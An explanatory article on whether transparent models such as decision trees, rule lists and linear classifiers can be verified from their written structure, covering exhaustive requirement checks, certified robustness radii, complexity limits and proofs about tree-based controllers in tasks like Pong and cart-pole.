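# Whether decision trees, linear classifiers and other transparent models can be verified from their structure alone

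## What does it mean to verify a model from its structure?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts cases into categories. It takes a list of *features*, such as a person's age, a blood-pressure reading or whether an email contains a certain word, and outputs a label such as "approve" or "reject". A training algorithm produces the classifier by fitting it to past cases. A large neural network consists of many numbers that mean little to anyone who inspects them, but several simpler methods produce a *transparent model*, which a person can write out in full and follow by hand. The *structure* of a transparent model is the set of rules, coefficients or probabilities written out this way, and doesn't include the training data, the training process or the software that runs the model.

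Many writers on machine learning recommend transparent models because people can check them by examining the structure, without running tests. Behind that recommendation lie three claims of very different strength:

- (a) A person can read the model and see what it will do.
- (b) A program can prove that the model meets a requirement for every input, by working on the written model.
- (c) Nobody needs anything beyond the written model to know how the deployed system behaves.

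Whether a person can check a model by reading it, whether a program can check it, and whether the system that uses it works correctly are separate questions. A set of 100,000 rules is too long for a person to check, but a program can go through it line by line. A model can also pass both checks while the system around it fails, because the fault can be in another part of the system.

### Three transparent models

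A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each branching point compares one feature with a value (is the diastolic blood pressure over 150?), the result picks out a branch, and after some number of tests the path ends in a leaf that carries a label. A rule list is a close relative: a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies fixes the label. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, and this is all of it:

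1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin's example here is a scoring sheet for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Four of its five lines can add a point each, and the fifth subtracts one if the person was 40 or older at release. The total runs from −1 to 4, and a table converts it into a risk, which is 11.9% at −1, 50% at 1 and 95.3% at 4.

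Naive Bayes uses a table of probabilities that records how common each label is, and how common each feature value is among cases with that label. For a new case, the classifier multiplies the relevant entries and picks the label with the largest product. Suppose 40% of a company's mail is spam, and the word "invoice" occurs in 5% of spam and 10% of other mail. An email containing the word scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for spam and 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for not spam, so the classifier labels it not spam. The method is "naive" because multiplying the entries assumes that the features are independent once the label is fixed.

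### Requirements, proofs and samples

A *requirement* is a precise statement of what the model must do or never do for a stated set of inputs. For example, a requirement for the Broward County rule list could be that it never predicts arrest for anyone over 23 with three or fewer prior offences. The first two rules apply only to people aged 23 or younger, and the third applies only to people with more than three prior offences. Everyone the requirement covers therefore gets the default prediction, "no arrest", which proves that the requirement holds without running the model on anyone. This is an *exhaustive check*, which covers every input in the stated set and ends in either a proof or a *counterexample*, a concrete input (or pair of inputs) on which the requirement fails.

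The model fails other requirements. One is that two people who differ only in sex get the same prediction, but a man and a woman of 19 with clean records get different ones. Another is that growing a year older never changes a prediction from no arrest to arrest, but a woman with two prior offences gets "no arrest" at 20 and "arrest" at 21. A reader could easily miss this second fault, even in a model of four lines.

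Testing a sample of inputs cannot verify a model in this way. Twenty yes/no features allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different inputs. If a model fails on exactly one of them, 10,000 random tests have slightly less than a 1% chance of hitting it. If all 10,000 tests pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 failing inputs. A computer could run all the million or so inputs, which would also be an exhaustive check and would work on any black box. But each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of inputs. Sixty allow about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take over 36,000 years to test at a million a second. Continuous features are worse, since a single measurement stored in the usual 64-bit format can take more than 10¹⁹ values. Checking the written form avoids this problem because the rule list sorts any number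 of people into four groups.

A small failure rate is tolerable for many uses. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces the field's habits to handwriting recognition, online advertising and other work where a single mistake does little harm. It contrasts these with high-stakes decisions, where even one false positive or false negative could be too many. Average accuracy on a sample is the wrong measure for such decisions.

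A more cautious view, close to strength (b), appears in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit. The survey summarises what it calls a common view, that black-box testing gives some confidence in a system and that being able to inspect the system allows further methods of verification. The strongest of these is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a formal specification, which the survey links to logic-based systems in particular. It also quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields distrust neural networks because nobody can feasibly prove "a good performance on all possible input combinations".

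A model's structure alone cannot prove good performance on every input, which is what Nusser's phrase requires. That proof would also need the right answer for every input, and the written model contains only its own answers. The proof above established that the rule list never predicts arrest for people over 23 with few prior offences, but finding out whether such people in fact stay out of custody requires evidence from Broward County. This is *validation*, which uses data or experience of use to find out whether a model does its job in the world. Verification, in the sense of strength (b), only compares the model with a written requirement. A model can satisfy every written requirement and still predict badly, or predict well on average and still break a requirement for some inputs.

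### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The modest form of strength (a) has been around for a long time. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm never sees an applicant's race but still rejects black applicants whom a panel of human judges rates as equally qualified. They suggest that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to learn why. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a web of linked probability tables), an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of people who used to live in poor areas. They claim only that reading the model gives the auditor a chance of finding the fault.

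Rudin makes the fullest argument, and she confines it mainly to high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She objects to keeping a black box and training a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model must misdescribe the black box somewhere, because if it matched everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which.

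Even perfect agreement in outputs would not show that the two models compute their answers in the same way. Age and criminal history correlate with race in all of Rudin's datasets, so an explanation that uses race can reproduce the outputs of a score that does not. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts, when its reporters fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. A transparent model avoids the problem because its explanation is the model. Strength (b) depends on the same fact, since a proof about the rule list applies directly to the model that makes the predictions. A proof about an approximate explanation applies to the original model only where the approximation is right.

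The usual objection is that transparent models predict less well. Nusser held this view, and Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also accept a trade-off between performance and transparency. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off when the data consist of meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet its rates of true and false positives on the Broward County data are similar to those of the short rule list. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. She concedes that good transparent models take expertise to build and can be computationally hard to find, and that some high-stakes application may need a black box, though she has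 not yet encountered such an application. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that neural networks have the advantage for images, sound and text, and propose networks with interpretable parts.

None of this guarantees how a model will behave on every input, and Rudin does not claim that it does. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and reading one may well lead to distrust. They also distinguish models whose full calculations a person can understand from models that a person can understand only in part. A network whose designers force its output to rise with one variable is in the second group. The reader knows little else about it, so it is not a transparent model in the sense used here.

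### Lipton's three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton objects to calling whole families of models interpretable, arguing that the word has no single meaning. He distinguishes three senses of transparency.

*Simulatability* is transparency of the whole model, meaning that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton points out that this could refer either to the size of the model or to the length of the calculation for one prediction, since a tree may have a vast number of nodes but a short path for any one case. A reader who follows one path learns what happens to one applicant, but needs the whole tree to know what happens to all of them.

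A model is *decomposable*, or transparent in its parts, if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A decision tree node that picks out patients with a diastolic pressure over 150 meets this standard, but a coefficient attached to an anonymous or heavily engineered feature does not. Lipton warns that even a plain coefficient can mislead. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

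*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, one can understand the shape of the error surface (the training error at every possible setting of the coefficients). One can also prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset, but there is no such proof for deep learning.

Lipton therefore has doubts about linear models. They do well on algorithmic transparency, but with thousands of features they are no longer simulatable, and they often need engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which makes them less decomposable. Rule lists and trees are no better in principle, and Lipton thinks a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. MIRI also worries about scale, and notes that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network.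 Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, also challenges the conventional division between transparent and black-box models, but does so by arguing, against critics of black-box software, that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

Lipton's argument seriously weakens strength (a) as a claim about model families, because knowing that a model is a decision tree does not settle whether anyone can read it. Experiments are needed to determine how soon readers fail. Strength (b) suffers much less, because a program can routinely check a long list of rules that would exhaust a person, although the computation required grows steeply once many trees vote together. Proof also loses some of its value where decomposability fails. For example, a program can prove that raising feature 17 never lowers the score, but nobody can judge how useful that proof is without knowing what feature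 17 measures.

### Recipe, fitted model, running program

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "model" for three different things. The *training recipe* is the name of the algorithm, its settings and the training data. The *fitted model* is the function that training produced, with all its numbers fixed. The *running program* is the software that receives the inputs, computes the function and passes on the result. "Logistic regression", a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, names only part of a recipe, so nobody can tell from the name whether the coefficient for vaccination is positive. That can be read from the fitted model, and strengths (a) and (b) are claims about the fitted model.

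Lipton's algorithmic transparency describes the training algorithm, but two later surveys that borrow his scheme lose this distinction. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that because a user can understand a linear model's error surface, the user can understand "how the model will act in every situation it may face". This doesn't follow, because the error surface shows where training will end up, while working out what the model does to a given applicant requires the resulting coefficients. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, redefine algorithmic transparency as understanding the procedure by which a model generates its output. They count a nearest-neighbour classifier as transparent because it finds the most similar stored case and copies its label, but they exclude neural networks because training can only approximate a solution.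 They therefore judge one model by how it predicts and the other by how it was trained. A neural network's prediction procedure is also fully explicit arithmetic, though it is far too long to follow.

That sentence about "every situation" is the closest any of these sources comes to strength (c), and it concerns only the model, not the software around it. None of them says outright that the written model is enough to know how a deployed system behaves. An argument can still imply this by moving from a readable model to a dependable system without discussing what lies between them. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introduction from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes close to this in its opening, which says that people study how to understand a system's decisions and that "this way" operators can ensure that the system works as intended. This is harmless as a loose statement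 of purpose, but taken literally it leaves out the running program.

Several of the same writers supply evidence against (c). Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS surveys and sometimes decide bail outcomes. She calculates that with 130 entries and an error rate of 1% per entry, more than half of all surveys would contain a mistake; if the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%. A flawless model would return the wrong score for many of those people, and no proof about the model would reveal it. MIRI quotes a 1993 paper by Fox with a longer list of things that defeat a verified design: transient hardware faults, user errors, problems at the interfaces with databases and instruments, and incompatible versions of software. Fox adds that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von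 Eschenbach (2021) goes furthest from (c). He concludes that the effort should go into making the whole social and technical setting of an AI system trustworthy, rather than just the system itself.

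## How can every behaviour of a decision tree be checked?

A single decision tree is easy to check exhaustively because its tests sort all possible inputs into non-overlapping groups, one for each leaf. If every test compares one feature with a fixed value, the inputs that reach a leaf form a *leaf box*, which is a range for each feature. A tree with L leaves is therefore equivalent to a list of L boxes and their labels. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) similarly defines a decision tree as a function with a constant output on each of a finite number of disjoint sets.

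Consider a small tree for loan applications. Its features are annual income in thousands, the ratio of debt to income, and age.

- For an income up to 30, approve if the debt ratio is at most 0.2, and refuse otherwise.
- For an income above 30, refuse if the debt ratio exceeds 0.4. Otherwise approve if the income is at most 60. Above 60, refuse applicants aged 25 or under and approve the rest.

This tree has six leaves, so six boxes cover every possible applicant:

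| Leaf | Income | Debt ratio | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 30 | up to 0.2 | any | approve |
| B | up to 30 | above 0.2 | any | refuse |
| C | above 30 | above 0.4 | any | refuse |
| D | above 30, up to 60 | up to 0.4 | any | approve |
| E | above 60 | up to 0.4 | up to 25 | refuse |
| F | above 60 | up to 0.4 | above 25 | approve |

### Requirements on one applicant

Suppose the lender requires that the tree never approve anyone with a debt ratio above 0.4. Only the approving leaves could break this requirement. Their boxes stop at a ratio of 0.2 (leaf A) or 0.4 (leaves D and F), so the requirement holds for every applicant. The tree fails a second requirement, that it never refuse anyone with a debt ratio of 0.2 or less. Of the refusing leaves, B and C contain only higher ratios, but E includes some in this range. For example, the tree refuses a 22-year-old with an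 income of 70 and a debt ratio of 0.1.

Checking a requirement on single inputs generally takes one pass over the leaves. If the requirement forbids an output within some box of inputs, that box overlaps a leaf's box exactly when their ranges overlap on every feature. A tree with 1,000 leaves and 20 features needs at most 20,000 range comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. A perfectly balanced tree of depth 20 has just over a million leaves and, with the same 20 features, needs at most about 21 million comparisons.

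Some trees have more complicated tests. *Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool whose trees can test any formula built from arithmetic and logic, such as whether the product of two features exceeds a third. The inputs that reach a leaf then no longer form a box. The tool turns each branch into a logical formula stating that if all the conditions on the path hold, the output is the leaf's label. The user writes one condition that every positive prediction must satisfy and another for every negative prediction. A *constraint solver*, a program that decides whether any input satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then looks for an input that follows a branch and breaks the user's condition. This is still one pass over the leaves, but each step can take much longer than comparing ranges.

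### Requirements on two applicants

Another reasonable requirement is that more income never turns approval into refusal. The tree violates it if, for two applicants with the same debt ratio and age, it approves the one with the lower income and refuses the other. Any violation involves one approving leaf and one refusing leaf, so there are nine pairs to check. A pair allows a violation if some debt ratio and age fit both boxes and the refusing box allows a higher income than the approving one.

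| Approving leaf | Refusing leaf | Can more income lead from the first to the second? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | No, no debt ratio fits both |
| A | C | No, no debt ratio fits both |
| A | E | **Yes**, for ages up to 25 and debt ratios up to 0.2 |
| D | B | No, incomes in B are lower |
| D | C | No, no debt ratio fits both |
| D | E | **Yes**, for ages up to 25 and debt ratios up to 0.4 |
| F | B | No, incomes in B are lower |
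| F | C | No, no debt ratio fits both |
| F | E | No, no age fits both |

Two pairs fail, and both include leaf E. An applicant aged 22 with a debt ratio of 0.1 gets a loan at an income of 25 (leaf A) or 50 (leaf D), but not at 70 (leaf E). Changing leaf E's label to "approve" would repair the tree, if the lender is willing to lend to the applicants who reach that leaf.

The requirement holds the debt ratio fixed, but someone whose income rises while their debt stays the same ends up with a lower ratio. If the requirement held the debt fixed instead, income and debt ratio would change together, so comparing ranges one feature at a time would not always be enough. The same two pairs fail under that version too.

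A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000 pairs of leaves with different labels, which can still be checked quickly. The balanced tree of depth 20 could have about 275 billion, so requirements that compare inputs become slow to check at much smaller tree sizes than requirements on single inputs do.

### How far an input is from another decision

The boxes also show how far an input can move before the decision changes. An input's *certified radius* is a distance within which the decision provably stays the same. For a tree, this is the distance to the nearest leaf box with a different label. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, compute it leaf by leaf. For each feature, the gap is how far the input would have to move to enter the box's range, or zero if it is already inside. The distance to the box is the largest of these gaps,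 because all features may move at once.

The features first need a common scale, since otherwise a change of 0.3 in the debt ratio would count as smaller than a change of 1 in income. Here, one step is 10 in income, 0.1 in the debt ratio or five years of age. The 22-year-old with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.1 is in leaf D. Leaf E is one step away, because income would have to rise above 60. Leaf B is two steps away and leaf C three. The radius is therefore one step. If each of the three figures in the application is wrong by up to one step, the correct figures would still lead to approval.

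Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani state robustness as a requirement on every input at once: no disturbance below a set size may change the output. Over continuous features, only a tree with the same output everywhere can satisfy this, because two neighbouring boxes with different labels always have inputs just on either side of their border. A radius is informative for a particular input, or for a set of inputs that stays away from the borders. (Very close to a border, the result can also depend on how the running program rounds numbers.)

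### Rule lists and unordered rule sets

Each rule in a rule list applies only to inputs that no earlier rule has matched, so its region is a box with pieces cut out, rather than a whole box like that of a tree's leaf. For example, the third rule in the Broward County list applies to people with more than three prior offences, except for men aged 18 to 20, whom the first rule already covers. This is easy to follow with four rules, but with a hundred, a checker has to find an input that matches none of the first ninety-nine to reach the last.

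A *rule set* has no order. In the version that Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, all the rules give the same label, and inputs that match no rule get a default label. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of these rules and refuses everyone else:

- employed and not a homeowner
- a homeowner without savings
- has savings and is not employed
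- employed, a homeowner and has savings

Together, the four rules approve seven of the eight possible kinds of applicant, although each rule looks restrictive on its own. They leave out only people with no job, no home and no savings. If the lender added a fifth rule to approve those people, the set would approve everyone, but a reader could not tell that from any single rule.

Each rule is an "and" of conditions and the rule set is an "or" of rules, so the set covers every input if this "or of ands" formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for every input. Deciding whether it is a tautology is a well-known coNP-complete problem in logic. One uncovered input proves that coverage is incomplete, but nobody knows a method of proving complete coverage that stays fast on every large rule set, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Constraint solvers settle many large cases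 quickly, but they cannot guarantee a quick answer for every case.

Trees avoid the problem because their boxes never overlap. With yes/no features, a rule with k conditions matches 1/2ᵏ of all inputs. The four lending rules happen not to overlap, so together they match 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 of all inputs. If rules overlap, the sum counts some inputs more than once, so a total of 1 or more doesn't prove that the rules cover every input.

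Rewriting a rule set as a tree removes the overlaps, but the tree can be enormous. For example, suppose 40 warning signs are arranged in 20 pairs, and each of 20 rules refuses applicants who show both signs of one pair. The tree must approve all 2²⁰ combinations in which an applicant shows exactly one sign of every pair. No two of these combinations can share a leaf, because every path to approval must include a test for the missing sign in each pair. The tree therefore needs over a million approving leaves to replace 20 rules that fit on a page.

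Ordyniak and colleagues compare trees, lists and sets with yes/no features on four questions. The first is which features are enough to fix a decision, whatever values the others take. In the loan tree, income and age fix the refusal of the 22-year-old with an income of 70, because the tree refuses anyone with that age and income at any debt ratio. The second is which features could change the decision if their values changed. The third is which combinations of values guarantee a given label for everyone who has them, and the fourth is which combinations rule it out.

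For one tree, a program can check whether a set of feature values is sufficient for a decision by deleting every branch that contradicts those values and seeing whether the remaining leaves all have the same label. It can then drop features one at a time until it can drop no more. This finds a sufficient set with no unnecessary features in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. All four questions can be answered this quickly for one tree. For one rule list or rule set, all four are NP-hard or coNP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case, even if each rule has only a few conditions. Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is NP-hard even for one tree, but finding the smallest change that flips a decision takes only polynomial time.

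These are worst-case results, and they depend on the number of rules being large. Ordyniak and colleagues also prove that for any fixed number of rules, all four questions can be answered in polynomial time. A list as short as the Broward County one is easy to check. In longer lists, a program can still find small changes that flip a decision if the rules are short. The time is at most proportional to aᵏ times the square of the list's size, where a is the largest number of conditions in a rule and k is the number of features that may change. With three conditions per rule and four changes, aᵏ is only 81.

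### Trees that steer a machine

The loan tree makes one decision about each applicant, but a controller makes many in sequence, because the machine moves after each decision and its new state becomes the next input. Proving that a controller is safe therefore requires reasoning about long chains of decisions and how the machine responds to each one.

Bastani and colleagues wanted to build controllers that a program could verify. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, works well with neural networks, but the researchers found that an existing method for training trees this way failed even on simple problems. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a network and then fits a tree to imitate it. It runs the current tree, records the states that come up, looks up the network's action in each one, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. States where a wrong action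 would lose a lot of reward appear more often in the training data. This keeps the trees small, because they use fewer branches on states where the choice of action hardly matters. Imitation doesn't guarantee that the tree is safe, so any proof of safety has to be about the tree itself.

The largest tree that Bastani and colleagues verified has 769 nodes and controls the paddle in the Atari game Pong. It averaged the maximum score of 21 over 50 games. They had no mathematical model of how the game moves, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. Instead, they computed its certified radius at five random states, which took just under 2.9 seconds each. They also ran Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, on a network at the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and hit a one-hour limit on the fifth, even though it measured the radius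 far less precisely. The network was not the one the tree had imitated, but the speed difference is large enough to be convincing.

People would struggle to follow a tree of that size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always compute the rules behind an action in VIPER's trees, but that a deep tree fails Lipton's test of simulatability.

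To prove that a tree's paddle would never miss the ball during a whole game, Bastani and colleagues built a simpler Pong with no opponent, in which a ball bounces off the walls and a paddle guards the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. The proof starts with the ball anywhere in the top half of the screen and shows that it always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies from the new position, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length. Both the tree and the ball's motion consist of linear pieces, so the researchers could write all 40 steps as linear inequalities and use the constraint solver Z3 to search for a way to lose.

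Z3 found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so the tree had acquired it by imitating the network imperfectly. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose a bad action and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units, without changing the tree, also fixed the fault. After either repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

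The third problem, cart-pole, is a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion. In the version of cart-pole that Schilling and colleagues use as an example, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so ten steps would last 0.2 seconds.

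Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the cart and pole settle into balance. Neither the tree nor the network achieved this. Both had earned a perfect reward, but the reward only required the pole to stay up. They then trained another tree to imitate a controller from classical control theory, and proved that with this tree the system returns to balance from any start within 0.03 of the balanced state on each variable. This proof also relies on leaf boxes. It applies inside the one box that contains the balanced state, where a single linear formula sets the force on the cart. It also approximates the motion, but more accurately.

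### Why the controlled system is harder to check than the tree

The cart-pole tree in the conference slides by Schilling and colleagues has three leaves. It pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014. Otherwise, it pushes left if the angular velocity is at most −0.201 and right if it is higher. The slides also show the equations for the cart and pole, which involve sines, cosines and a fraction with a squared cosine in the denominator. Nobody can tell whether the pole will fall by reading the tree alone, even though it is easy to read, because the outcome also depends on these equations.

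Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that, with no limit on time, whether a tree-controlled system stays safe is undecidable, so no program can answer the question correctly in every case. This holds even when the motion depends only on the chosen action and not on the current state. Such a system can still imitate any computer program, because the tree repeatedly tests the state and changes it through its actions. For a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. For nonlinear motion, the question with no time limit is undecidable even without a controller.

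Schilling and colleagues also point out that step-by-step proofs can miss unsafe behaviour. A controller reads the state at regular intervals, but the machine keeps moving in between, and a proof that covers only the readings doesn't check that movement. Their example is a quadrotor drone that has to stay inside a safe corridor. It can be inside at every reading and still leave the corridor briefly between two of them.

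Their method starts with the set of all allowed initial states and sends it down the tree, splitting it wherever a test divides it, so that each piece has a single action. For each piece, the program computes a region that contains every state the system could pass through under that action before the next reading. It then repeats the process with the states at the end of the interval. If no region touches an unsafe state, the system is safe. The regions usually include some states the system can't reach, so the method can fail to prove that a safe system is safe, but it never passes an unsafe one.

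Tracking sets of states is more awkward for a decision tree than for a neural network, which usually gives similar actions for similar states. Two states on either side of a tree's threshold can get opposite actions, which send the pieces of a set in different directions. A tree with three leaves has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of leaves over ten steps and about 10⁹⁵ over 200, although most of these can never happen. The alternative is to write out all the steps as one large formula, as Bastani and colleagues did. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares the two approaches and finds that tracking sets is often more manageable, but that errors can build up and make the result too cautious.

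A proof can still sometimes cover unlimited time. If a further step adds no new states, the program has found every state the system can ever reach. Schilling and colleagues report such proofs for some of their systems. This is especially useful when the state consists of whole numbers with upper and lower limits, because the number of states is then finite. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) use it to verify controllers made of many trees, storing large sets of states as compact diagrams. They report that this is faster and verifies more controllers than the earlier method in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, which groups similar states together.

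### Longer proofs for cart-pole

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that a ten-step proof provides little evidence about a longer run. They used VIPER to train 21 cart-pole trees of their own and tried to verify them for 200 steps, but none passed. For 20 of them, they found actual starting states from which the pole fell or the cart left its track before step 200.

Controllers with good average performance still had these failures. König and colleagues selected six controllers with nearly perfect scores, three of the VIPER trees and three trees they had trained directly. All six passed a ten-step check, but none passed a 200-step check. One of the VIPER trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, 1,000 test runs would have about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure. These results don't contradict the 2018 proof, which covered a different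 tree and only ten steps.

An "unsafe" result from their verifier is weaker evidence than a "safe" one because the verifier tracks sets that are slightly too large. A set that extends just past a threshold gains an extra piece with a different action. When they divided the starting states behind a reported violation into 16 parts and checked each separately, every part stayed safe for longer than the original set in 16 of 21 cases. The verified step counts therefore understate how long some controllers remain safe.

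König and colleagues then used the verifier's counterexamples for further training. They traced each one back to an earlier state from which the controller could still recover, started half of the new training runs from such states, and verified the controller again. On cart-pole, the average number of verified safe steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without counterexamples reached at least 85.2, so repeated training and checking accounted for much of the gain. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, possibly because the new training runs stopped at step 200 while the score counted 500 steps.

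The method did better on mountain car, in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The task's state has only two variables, position and velocity. None of the 12 original controllers provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. After retraining with counterexamples, 53 of 60 runs produced a controller that did, compared with 46 of 60 when retraining without them. Cart-pole has four variables, and no run there produced a proof covering all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs that used counterexamples, the verifier ran out of memory first.

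## What do the coefficients of a linear classifier settle?

A linear classifier separates the inputs it accepts from those it refuses with one straight boundary, rather than with leaf boxes. It accepts an input x if the score w·x + b is at least zero, a rule usually written as sign(w·x + b). Here w holds the coefficients, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all features. For example, if w = (3, −2) and b = −1, the input x = (1, 0.5) scores 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the classifier accepts it. Checks on the fitted model take w and b as given, regardless of how training produced them.

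### Checks that need one pass over the coefficients

Each feature's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the other features. To find the lowest score over a box of inputs, a checker can therefore set each feature separately, to the bottom of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the top if it is negative. If x₁ ranges from 0.9 to 1.2 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest score is at (0.9, 0.7), where it is 2.7 − 1.4 − 1 = 0.3. This is above zero, so the classifier accepts every input in the box. If x₂ can go up to 0.9, the lowest score falls to −0.1 at (0.9, 0.9), and that input is a counterexample. With 1,000 features, this method finds the lowest-scoring corner in 1,000 multiplications, even though the box has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners.

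Monotonicity is easier still. Raising x₁ alone can never turn acceptance into refusal, because its coefficient is positive, and raising x₂ alone can never turn refusal into acceptance. On the loan tree, the same kind of requirement meant comparing nine pairs of leaves. The word "alone" matters, though. If every extra unit of x₁ brings two units of x₂ with it, the score changes by 3 − 4 = −1, so more of x₁ now counts against the applicant. (Nor does a sign reveal what causes what in the world, although people often read it that way.)

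The certified radius also has a formula, |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because moving every feature by up to r changes the score by at most r times that sum. At x = (1, 0.5) the radius is 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.2. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.2 gives (0.8, 0.7), which scores zero and so lies on the boundary.

For ordinary straight-line distance, the divisor is the Euclidean length of w, √(3² + 2²) = √13 ≈ 3.61. The radius is then about 0.277, and the nearest point on the boundary is roughly (0.77, 0.65). This radius is larger than 0.2 because an input that moves 0.277 in a straight line cannot move that far along both features at once. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) cites proofs that this radius is sound (no input within it gets a different decision) and complete (any larger radius includes an input that does). The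 proofs assume exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can make the computed radius too large.

### Yes/no features and the subset-sum problem

The worst-score check works just as well for yes/no features, because the lowest score over a box is always at a corner. Questions that require an input's score to meet two conditions at once are harder.

Suppose a lender awards 3, 5, 7 and 9 points for four yes/no features and approves everyone who reaches a pass mark. The lender wants to know whether raising the mark by one point would change any decision. The 16 possible kinds of applicant score 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 21 and 24. Nobody can score exactly 11, so scoring sheets with pass marks of 11 and 12 make the same decision about every applicant. Raising the mark from 12 to 13 turns away two kinds of applicant: those with only the 3-point and 9-point features, and those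 with only the 5-point and 7-point features.

If all the points are whole numbers, pass marks of t and t + 1 give the same classifier exactly when no subset of the points adds up to t. Checking whether such a subset exists is the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-complete. Any program that could always tell quickly whether two linear classifiers ever disagree could also solve subset-sum quickly, which nobody knows how to do. As with the coverage of a rule set, one input is enough to prove a disagreement, but it is hard to prove that there is none.

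When the points are small whole numbers, dynamic programming makes the problem easy again. The program lists the totals an applicant can reach, adding one feature at a time. The list starts with 0. The 3-point feature extends it to 0 and 3, and the 5-point feature extends it to 0, 3, 5 and 8. Combinations with the same total share one entry, so the list never grows longer than the largest possible total plus one. For 60 features worth up to 100 points each, the list has at most 6,001 entries, and the calculation takes about 360,000 steps, far fewer than testing every possible applicant.

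This method can easily handle Rudin's scoring sheets, which assign only a few points for each item. It usually can't handle coefficients taken directly from a training program, because scaling a coefficient such as 0.7318205946 up to a whole number gives ten digits, and the list of totals can then run into the billions. Rounding the coefficients to two digits makes the classifier much easier to check, but the result applies only if the lender deploys the rounded version.

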